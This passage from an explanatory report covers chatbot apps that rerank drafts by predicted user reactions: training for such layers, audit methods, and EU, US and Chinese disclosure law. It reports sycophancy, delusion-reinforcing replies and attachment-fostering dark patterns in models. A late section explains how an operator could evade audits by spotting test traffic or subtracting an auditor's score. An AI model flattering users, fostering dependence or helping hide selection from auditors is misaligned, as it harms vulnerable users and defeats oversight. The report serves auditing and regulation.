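A developer that knows what the operator's layer does can train the model with it in mind. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually train a model as if users would see its first draft. If the product will show only the best of four drafts, the quality of the best one matters most, because users never see the other three.

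InfAlign adjusts the reward before ordinary reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, the software draws 100 replies from the original model and replaces a reply's raw score with the share of those 100 that it beats. This is an estimate of the quantile $F$ used earlier. The software then applies a function chosen to suit the layer. For best-of-four, a nearly optimal choice is

$$\Phi(F) = e^{10F}.$$

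The lowest-ranked reply scores 1, a median reply 148 and the best reply about 22,000, so training focuses on getting the model to produce excellent replies, even if it does so only some of the time.

The method can also prepare a model for an adversary who picks the *worst* of several drafts. With four drafts, a good choice of reward is $-e^{-10F}$. The penalty is 1 for the worst reply, 0.007 for the median and almost zero for the best, so the model gains mainly by avoiding very bad replies.

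The researchers tested a small PaLM 2 model and used a larger one as the judge. They measured how often the trained model beat the original when both went through the same selection step. InfAlign improved on the best rival method by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries with best-of-four selection, and by up to 5% for harmlessness against the adversary.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that, in general, the right reward depends on the base policy, the selection procedure and the score. For best-of-n, converting scores to ranks removes much of this dependence. Models trained for two or four drafts also beat the rival methods at 32, so the developer doesn't need to know exactly how many drafts the operator will draw.

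The developer does need to know what the operator ranks drafts by, because the theory assumes the layer selects with the same score the developer trained on. Suppose the developer trains for best-of-four on accuracy, but the headache app selects the draft that users are most likely to answer. The training will have penalized inaccurate drafts less because the layer was expected to discard them, and the app may show them to users. Training for a layer the operator doesn't use could be worse than ignoring layers altogether.

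A developer that doesn't know how its operators score drafts could train its model as if every operator picked the least safe one. This should make rare bad replies rarer. It would do little about a reranker that ranks replies that name rare causes above those that name common ones, because both kinds of reply would score about the same for safety.

### Who should answer for what

Each company should be responsible for what it controls and can see. The developer can measure how often its model produces bad drafts and how much the drafts vary, and can publish the prompts and number of drafts it tested. It should also say that its results don't cover products that work differently.

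The operator chooses the selection target and holds the drafts that users never saw. It is therefore the one that can test the whole product, and it shouldn't offer the developer's system card as a substitute. But the developer isn't off the hook if it learns that an operator is selecting for dependence, because it can cut off that operator's access. (The law divides these duties in its own way, as a later section explains.)

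A company that builds both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has no excuse for testing only the model. Testing the whole product isn't enough either if the test measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B test liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no provider sees the prompts or can withdraw access. An operator can also retrain the model on its users' reactions. Google's framework warns that releasing a model's weights may let others remove any safeguards trained into it or deployed with it. Once the model has been changed, the developer's assurance applies only to the copy it released. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer may never find out about a breach.

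In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, reranking had its largest effects on persuasion in Llama models, which are open-weight. Chai also built its chatbot on an open-weight model, GPT-J. The difference between open and closed models may be smaller for prompts. DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, the two open-weight models that Salvi and colleagues tested, did not differ significantly from the three closed ones in how well they steered shoppers.

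Open weights make a developer's claims easier to check. Without the developer's permission, a researcher can download the same model, generate thousands of drafts, add any reranker or user profile, and measure what changes. To learn what a particular app does, the researcher would still need the operator's reranker or a way to test the app from outside.

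## What tests can show that a product selects for user reactions?

An outsider who suspects that the headache app chooses replies for their effect on users can only send it messages and read its replies. This can show that the replies are biased in some direction, but seldom why. The operator's records can usually show why, because they include the scores and the unsent drafts.

### Paired accounts

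An auditor can open two accounts that differ only in how much worry about health appears in their histories, then ask from each about a headache that has lasted three days. If the worried account gets alarming replies more often over many such pairs, something in the app responds to worry. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) applies a similar method to AI browser assistants. The researchers revealed a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests to an assistant, asked it test questions, and compared the answers with those from a session in which they had revealed nothing.

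The largest recent audit of this kind examined a social media platform. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 written personas, deciding which posts to like and whom to follow. The 80 accounts for each persona behaved by the same rules. Twenty served as a baseline, and three other groups of twenty differed from it in the age, gender or location that X could see or infer.

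Averaged over all personas, these changes barely changed the share of toxic, political or polarizing posts that X's algorithm added. But the effects varied between personas more than chance would explain, and the same change could raise exposure for one persona and lower it for another. About twice as many effects on individual personas were significant as chance would produce, so perhaps half of the significant effects were false positives. So the audit is good evidence that X treated some users differently, but weaker evidence about which ones.

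With an assistant, a difference between paired accounts doesn't show that the product selects for user reactions, because a model that reads a user's profile may write more alarming drafts without any reranker. The auditor can check this by giving the model the same profile through its API. Varying the profile and the earlier conversation separately also helps, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does with 13 combinations of the two on the same 3,298 test items.

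### The same question every week

Suppose 20% of the app's replies to one question begin with rare causes in March, and 45% do in June. About sixty replies from each month would be enough to detect that change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes a protocol for this kind of repeated questioning, designed for brand recommendations.

However, the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. Two months later, the pattern at the same API address had reversed.

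The auditor should therefore send the question to both the app and the API on the same day. If the app's replies change over time while the model's replies through the API do not, the operator's software is probably the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to monitor the model by requesting a single token at a time and tracking the probabilities the API reports for it. This method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. However, repeated tests cannot reveal a reranker that was there from the start and never changed.

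### Ranking the app's reply among the model's own

X also offers users a chronological feed, which Morosini and colleagues used as a baseline for its algorithm. The headache app has no such option, but an auditor who knows which model the app uses can use that model as the baseline.

For each test message, the auditor draws 100 replies from the model through the API, scores each for how likely a user is to answer it, and finds the quantile at which the app's reply falls. If the app simply shows the model's first draft, every quantile is equally likely and the average over many messages is 0.5. If it shows the best of $n$ drafts by the same score, the quantile $F$ has the density $nF^{n-1}$ derived earlier, and its average is

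$$\int_0^1 F \cdot nF^{\,n-1}\, dF = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If a product picks the draft with the best predicted user reaction out of four, its replies should have an average rank of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, when compared with unselected drafts from the same model. Without selection, the average over thirty messages would typically fall within about 0.05 of 0.5, so a few dozen replies are plenty to tell the two cases apart.

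An outsider won't know the app's real score, though, and has to guess at it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the auditor's score and the real one among drafts of the same message. Under the bell-curve assumptions, selection shifts the auditor's score by $\rho\, a_n$ standard deviations, where $a_n$ is the gain from choosing the best of $n$ (1.03 for four drafts). A one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the shift needs about

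$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{\rho\, a_n}\right)^2$$

replies.

| Correlation with the real score | Shift with 4 drafts (standard deviations) | Replies needed, 4 drafts | Replies needed, 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 32 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 90 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 810 | 275 |

With a correlation of 0.3 and four drafts, the average quantile is only about 0.59, but the test still needs just ninety messages, which a student with a laptop could send. The auditor can also save on API fees by using ten reference replies per message instead of a hundred, which raises the number of messages needed by only about a fifth.

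A null result is harder to interpret, because the auditor doesn't know $\rho$. Ninety replies with no shift could mean that the app doesn't select, or that the auditor guessed the wrong score. Trying more scores makes false positives more likely. An auditor who tests twenty unrelated traits at the 5% level will find at least one tilt 64% of the time in an app that selects for nothing.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use nearly the same procedure to check whether a company serves the model it claims to. They send 100 ordinary prompts, get one reply to each, and rank it among 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model. They rank replies by how predictable the words are to that copy, so the test responds to many kinds of change, not just a lean towards what users like. They simulated companies that altered anywhere from none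 to all of their replies. Averaged over that range, the test detected hidden safeguard-disabling prompts at least 86% of the time, but almost never detected mild compression of the model's weights.

Zhu and colleagues' score requires a local copy of the model, which limits their test to open models. A test for user reactions needs only sample replies, so it can also work on a closed model that has an API.

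### Other causes of the same tilt

An average quantile of 0.59 could come from a reranker, but also from a system prompt that tells the model to be warm, from memory, or from a different version of the model.

Undisclosed changes to models are common. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent 25 prompts to services that offered Meta's Llama models, collected about ten replies to each, and compared them with replies from Meta's released weights. The replies differed detectably for 11 of the 31 combinations of service and model they tested, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Compression, watermarking or a mistake in the settings could explain such differences. When Zhu and colleagues ran this test on one service, it always reported a mismatch, mainly because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply.

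The most thorough comparison of chat apps with APIs is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, by Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026). Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the apps and the APIs within seconds of each other, with memory switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps.

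One test used two versions of each personal quarrel, reversing who was in the wrong, and measured how often the assistant sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. For Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode, the difference was 19 points.

Nobody outside the companies knows what causes those gaps, so they don't show that the companies select for approval. Adding published versions of the apps' system prompts to the API requests only reduced the average gap across all the tests from 6.5 points to 6.4, and changing the sampling settings didn't close it either. Wang, Baumann and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the app and API ran the same version of each model. The app doesn't always do worse than the API. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly through the API as in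 ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT.

Memory can have a large effect by itself. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask the same questions through their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the request was to recommend companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of API replies but only 35% of replies from people's own accounts.

An auditor can rule out some causes, because a reranker can only choose among the drafts the model produces. Suppose the app recommends a video consultation in 40% of its replies and the model alone does so in 1%. A reranker alone would need at least 51 drafts per message to close that gap, which hardly any operator would pay for, so a prompt or a retrained model is much more likely. A long reply that starts to appear almost at once also probably didn't go through a reranker like the headache app's, which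 compares finished drafts. A slow reply is no evidence of a reranker, since the model may just be slow.

A modest tilt could come from any of these causes. Testing them on a copy of the app doesn't solve this problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy is unlikely to be faithful unless the auditor knows both the underlying model and the system prompt.

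### Benchmarks of manipulative design

An auditor can look for the behaviour that selection would be expected to produce, rather than for selection itself. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to bring out six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions. They tested 14 models, all now old, and used three of those models to judge the replies.

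On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern being tested, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. "User retention", which here means fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts designed for it. Sycophancy appeared in 13%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour.

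DarkBench tested the models without the private prompts and other layers of real products. The models encouraged attachment 77% of the time even without a reranker, so an app that does the same isn't necessarily selecting for it. An auditor would have to run the benchmark on both the app and its underlying model and compare the results.

The setup also doesn't show what a reranker could do, because Kran and colleagues took one reply per prompt, at a setting that makes the model give its most predictable answer. A model that passes might still produce a clinging reply one time in ten, which is often enough for a reranker to find one. Sampling each prompt several times would reveal such replies and cost little more.

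### Asking the people who use it

Surveys are a poor way to detect selection. Few shoppers in the bookshop experiment noticed that the assistant was steering them, and users of a reranked app have even less evidence, because they never see the drafts it rejected. If the app selects for approval, successful selection will also tend to look like no selection in the survey results, because the users it has pleased most will report that nothing is wrong.

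### Opening the software

According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), current audits mostly test either a model in isolation or a finished product from outside, so they miss the components in between. Examining those components requires the company's cooperation or a legal right of access, which the next section covers.

The cheapest inside test is a list of every score the product uses, with the data each one learned from. Here is what one might look like for the headache app:

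| Score's name | What it learned from | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | Whether the user wrote back | Which draft appears |
| Helpfulness | Doctors' grades | Wording of the system prompt |
| User value | Return visits after 30 days | Which version of the app launches |

The middle column shows that two of the three scores depend on users' reactions, which their names barely indicate. The list has to include the measures used to choose between versions. Otherwise, a company could omit the measure that influences its product most, because it isn't applied to individual replies. The list can't show how much any score changes the replies.

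Logs of rejected drafts can show that a product selects for user reactions. All four drafts of a reply come from the same model, prompt and memory, so comparing them avoids the confounds of an outside test. For example, an auditor could take messages for which exactly one of the four drafts opens with rare causes. A reranker that doesn't favor or penalize such openings would choose that draft a quarter of the time. If the reranker chooses that draft half the time, about thirty such messages are enough to detect the difference. The logs don't show the effects of layers that act before drafting, such as a tuned prompt, or how users would have reacted to the drafts they never saw.

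The auditor also has to trust the logs. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare whole distributions of replies from checks that use the random seed used to generate a particular reply. If the app recorded its seeds, an auditor with the model could regenerate some of the rejected drafts and check whether they match the logs.

An auditor can measure the effect of a prompt, a router or a memory store by replaying stored conversations with that layer switched off. *CascadeLedger* (2026) does something similar for systems that pass questions between models, using event logs that let an auditor replay each routing decision. Replaying a single message gives a clean comparison, but replaying a whole conversation is harder because the user's second message answered the reply that the app actually showed. Once the replayed reply differs, the user's later messages have to be simulated, with all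 the problems of simulated users.

### Users who never get the layer

Only an experiment on people can measure what a layer does to them. The random-draft baseline described earlier is such an experiment for a reranker, and an operator can test any other layer by leaving it off permanently for a random group of users. Morosini and colleagues note that experiments run by platforms give the strongest causal evidence but are rare and happen at the platform's discretion.

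The group has to be kept long enough for long-term effects to appear. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a test in which ranking podcasts by their long-term appeal raised listening by 1.7% by the eighth week. According to the paper, early measurements can severely underestimate such effects. A short test can also show an effect in the wrong direction, as happened at Facebook and YouTube. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) gives a mathematical example in which a new algorithm keeps more users during an A/B test but permanently weakens the system's ability to keep them afterwards.

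The two groups must also not share training data. If the headache app fine-tunes its model on replies that the reranker chose and then uses that model for everyone, the reranker also influences the replies given to the group without it. The measured difference between the groups then shrinks even though the reranker's influence has grown. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) compares experimental designs for recommenders, including ones that train each group's algorithm only on that group's data. Doing this for a large language model would mean maintaining two models, which is expensive, but an operator that fine-tunes a small model could afford it.

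### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a layer makes one user in fifty worse off by half a standard deviation on some measure of well-being and doesn't affect the others. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it by the usual statistical standards takes about 157,000 people in each group. If the auditor could identify the vulnerable users beforehand, 63 of them in each group would be enough. An operator would find 63 such users among about 3,150 ordinary users.

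Auditors should decide in advance which groups of users to examine, such as people with health anxiety or people who use the app late at night, and report their results separately. The research on gameable users described earlier suggests that a system can learn to treat such people differently while scoring well overall. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) makes the broader point that a personalized system has a range of behaviours rather than a single one, and argues for auditing individual interactions.

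Averages over conversations have the same weakness. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 in ChatGPT had an average escalation score of only 0.28 per turn, but the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44. Most conversations were fairly calm, and a few were much worse. The study had 14 conversations per version, which was enough to show that these worse conversations occur but too few to show how extreme they can get.

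### Passing the audit and keeping the pressure

A company could recognize test traffic and switch the reranker off for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this tactic among the ways a provider could hide that it has swapped one model for another, along with randomly mixing the two models' outputs. Mixing makes the quantile test much harder. If the headache app reranks only one message in ten, the shift is a tenth as large, and the auditor with a correlation of 0.3 needs about 9,000 replies instead of 90. But the app would also lose nine tenths of its gain from reranking.

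A cheaper trick is available to a company that knows the auditor's score. It can subtract from its own score whatever the two have in common and rank drafts by the remainder. The auditor then sees no shift at all. With a correlation of 0.3, the company keeps

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 95\%$$

of the gain it was getting. Auditors would therefore do well to keep their scores private and change them often.

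Tests with inside access can also miss selection for user reactions. The operator can fine-tune its model on the reranker's choices and then delete the reranker. There would then be no rejected drafts to log and no score to list, and the app's replies would match those of its own model. Finding the selection would require a copy of the earlier model or a record of where the training data came from. A company could also train a "quality" score on labels from another model that had learned from clicks, so the list of scores would need to include the original source of every label.

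*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses secure hardware as a remedy for swapped models. Such hardware could also prove that a company runs the software it has declared, but someone would still have to judge whether that software selects for users' reactions.

A product can pass an audit even if the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. A reranker that relies on months of memory will show no sign of selecting for user reactions when the auditor's account is a day old. Researchers try to make their test accounts look real. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), for example, routed them through home internet connections in the United States, but this doesn't give an account a history. Recruiting real users provides that history and makes the test traffic very hard to recognize. In Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study, 800 people were paid $12 an hour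 to paste each question into their own accounts and copy back the answer. But every account then has a different memory, so the auditor can't tell whether a reranker selected the answer or the model simply drew on the user's profile.

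## What must companies disclose, and who can inspect them?

Outsiders can see a company's experiments and rejected drafts only if the company cooperates or the law compels it to. Suppose the company behind the headache app, which licenses its model from a large developer, also puts its reranker in a companion app. How much it must disclose depends on the country, the size of the product, and which app a regulator is examining.

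### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

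The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers whole systems, so it can apply to a reranker as well as a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. It can therefore cover influence that arises through selection without anyone planning it.

Article 5 probably still wouldn't cover the headache app. It is hard to call an accurate reply deceptive just because it lists the rare causes first, and one more message to an app is not significant harm. The case would be stronger if someone's health anxiety grew worse over months of such replies, but proving that the reranker was responsible would require records that only the operator has. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but health anxiety would qualify only if it amounted to a disability.

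The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from the ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Article 5 doesn't require an operator to disclose what its system selects for, so a regulator has to suspect a problem before it can investigate.

### Powers over models

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from developers, test a model through its programming interface or source code, and impose fines.

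Developers must keep documentation for the authorities that describes "what the model is designed to optimise for". This is close to what an auditor of the headache app would want to know, but it covers only the model. A developer that trained its model only on doctors' grades could truthfully write "accuracy", and the file would not mention the operator's reranker. Adding a reranker doesn't alter the weights, so the operator doesn't become a model provider with the same duty. When one company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the product as well.

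### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That article gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027.

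Each year, a service in this tier must assess the risks it creates, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider its recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", a phrase broad enough to include a router, a memory store or a reranker. The company must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. If the Commission asks, the company must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. "Testing" should cover A/B tests like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

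These are probably the strongest inspection rights that now apply to any general-purpose assistant, but they have gaps. The DSA requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, but ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. It is also unclear whether software that shows one of several drafts counts as a recommender system. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the designation raises to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

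Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of global revenue. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that X's chatbot, Grok, is already being investigated under the DSA. The headache app, with far fewer than 45 million users, has none of these duties.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law has no such size limit. Under current EU rules, a seller's pitch can count as misleading even if every statement in it is true, or if it leaves out something the average consumer needs to know. The renewal pitch in the subscription example is plausibly a misleading omission, although the company could answer that subscribers know how often they have used a course.

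On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would move these rules into a single regulation and add new ones. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that authorities would usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer. If the practice mainly affected a vulnerable group, they would judge it by its effect on the average member of that group, provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability. An operator whose reward model had learned to predict how anxious users react would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen their anxiety.

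Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Lawyers' examples are things like countdown timers and awkward cancellation pages, so it isn't obvious that the ban would cover choosing between two drafts of a reply.

Article 17 would let adults turn off four kinds of engagement feature. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists them as autoplay and other uninterrupted consumption, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent or well-timed use, and features that simulate personal relationships. Users of the companion app could turn off the simulated friendship. The list doesn't include ranking replies by predicted reaction, so users of the headache app would have nothing to turn off.

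Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, judges and authorities could require a company to disclose the design and operation of an online practice and its effect on consumer behaviour, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a reranker, that should mean disclosing what it selects for and the results of live tests. A linked proposal would allow the Commission to inspect companies on site and have them explain their algorithms. But this power would cover only larger companies, and only infringements that reach at least two-thirds of member states that together have two-thirds of the EU's population, according to The National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* (2026).

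Traders would also have to consider fairness from the start of the design process. This duty has no specific process requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law*, 2026), so a company might not have to write down what it optimizes. In early December 2026 the Act was still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council can change it.

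### American companion laws and the FTC's questions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. The law places its duties on whoever makes the companion platform available, even if another company trained the model. It covers the companion app but probably not the headache app.

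New York passed a similar law earlier in 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users and to start conversations unprompted. Whether the law applies can therefore depend on two inference-time layers, memory and notifications.

Both laws mainly require operators to tell people that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicide risk. Neither requires an operator to reveal how it chooses replies. An early draft of California's bill would have required operators to undergo regular third-party audits and take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage use, but legislators removed both provisions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law, operators must instead report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention,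 starting in July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which might include records of its experiments. But people can sue only over something the law forbids, and it doesn't forbid selecting replies for engagement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has asked much better questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025). The order defines an AI companion broadly enough to include a chatbot that gives professional advice. Among other things, the companies had to describe:

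- any link they had drawn between revenue and how much people use the product;
- features designed to make chats longer or more frequent, and features likely to have that effect;
- how system prompts, filters, memories and chat history shape replies;
- the role of any third party in "generating or refining" replies;
- research on engagement, including A/B tests.

A company that answered these questions truthfully would reveal any engagement reranker it used, even if another company ran it. The order mentions re-ranking only as a way to reduce harm.

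The FTC also asked for the 75th and 95th percentiles of the time people spend chatting, which an average would not show. These figures could still miss the heaviest users, such as those who had Chai's longest conversations.

When the FTC announced the orders, it said they used its power to conduct studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". The orders went to seven companies and created no continuing duty for anyone else. The FTC could still bring a deception case against an operator that falsely advertised that it never selects for engagement, but an operator that said nothing about what it selects for would be much safer.

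### China's rule about goals

China's measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to regulating the selection target itself. Article 10, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction or dependence. An operator might argue that this doesn't apply because its goal is only to get another message. Article 8 partly closes that gap by banning excessive pandering that induces dependence and damages users' real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

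Other rules affect particular layers. Providers may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving, a rule that would cover replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Providers also need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. Because a reward model is also a model, this should limit the data an operator can use to train its reranker.

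Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the assessment to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the company on site. The required topics include how long people use the service, but not what the software optimizes.

China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which Toner, Creemers and Webster translated in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), fill some of that gap. They cover algorithms that rank and select information, and they require companies to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Of all the rules in these regimes, this requirement comes closest to making companies publicly disclose a selection target, though a company might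 try to satisfy it with a phrase like "to improve the user experience". The 2026 measures also require companion services to register their algorithms with the regulator.

The measures exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't offer continuing emotional interaction, so they would cover the companion app but not the headache app. They probably don't apply to providers based outside China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The threat of being ordered to stop the service is likely to matter more than the fine.

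### Who must tell whom about the reranker?

Suppose both apps operate in all three jurisdictions and are well below the DSA's size threshold. The rules now in force would require roughly the following:

| Who tells whom | Headache app | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells operator | EU: the model's capabilities and limits | The same |
| Operator tells developer | Only what their contract requires | The same |
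| Operator tells users | EU: that they are talking to an AI. China: probably the purpose of the ranking | The same, plus AI notices in California and New York |
| Operator tells regulators | Answers to specific demands | The same, plus a safety assessment and algorithm registration in China, and yearly reports in California from July 2027 |

None of these laws clearly requires the operator to tell the developer that it has added a reranker. The operator can also quote the developer's test results without mentioning the reranker, unless the omission is serious enough to mislead consumers. Both companies could comply with nearly everything in the table, and a user in Paris or Los Angeles would still have no way to learn that the app chose the alarming reply because people tend to answer it.

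No published decision under any of these laws appears to address a product that selects replies based on how it predicts users will react, so the legal arguments about such products are largely untested.

### Should selection targets be public?

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies' advantage in power and information makes it easier. If they are right, regulators who ban one design at a time will always be behind, and would do better to look at what companies optimize. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, says in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) that the new law must balance consumer protection against competitiveness. A duty to document every experiment would fall hardest on small firms.

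Companies can convincingly claim trade secrecy for a reward model's weights or training data, but much less convincingly for its target. Chai published its targets, and a rival that read the paper would still have lacked the conversations Chai had learned from. Detailed test results are more sensitive, but regulators already have ways to handle them. The FTC promised to report confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymous form, and the DSA allows companies to remove confidential material from the audit reports they publish.

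Privacy is a better objection, at least to opening the logs of rejected drafts. Those logs contain people's conversations about their health and marriages, and an inspector who reads them intrudes on users who never agreed to it. The objection hardly applies to a record of experiments, which can list what each test measured and which version won without including any messages.

The hardest objection to disclosure rules is that shops have always tried out slogans and kept those that sold, without having to file the results. A chat product differs only in degree, but it can test far more wordings and fit them to one person in private, where no competitor or journalist sees them. That is a good reason to let someone inspect the product, but not to suspect every sales assistant. Telling users what the product is optimized for wouldn't necessarily protect them, since "Sponsored" labels did little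 to change what people chose in the bookshop experiment.

As a reasonable compromise, operators could publish a short statement of what each layer selects for and keep their experiment records for inspectors. The statement would take little effort to write and would give researchers a specific claim to test. Rejected drafts could stay private unless a regulator had grounds to ask for a sample. The case for this rule is strongest for health and companion products, where a user's reaction is a poor guide to whether a reply helped. Most of those products would be exempt if the rule applied only above a threshold of 45 million users.
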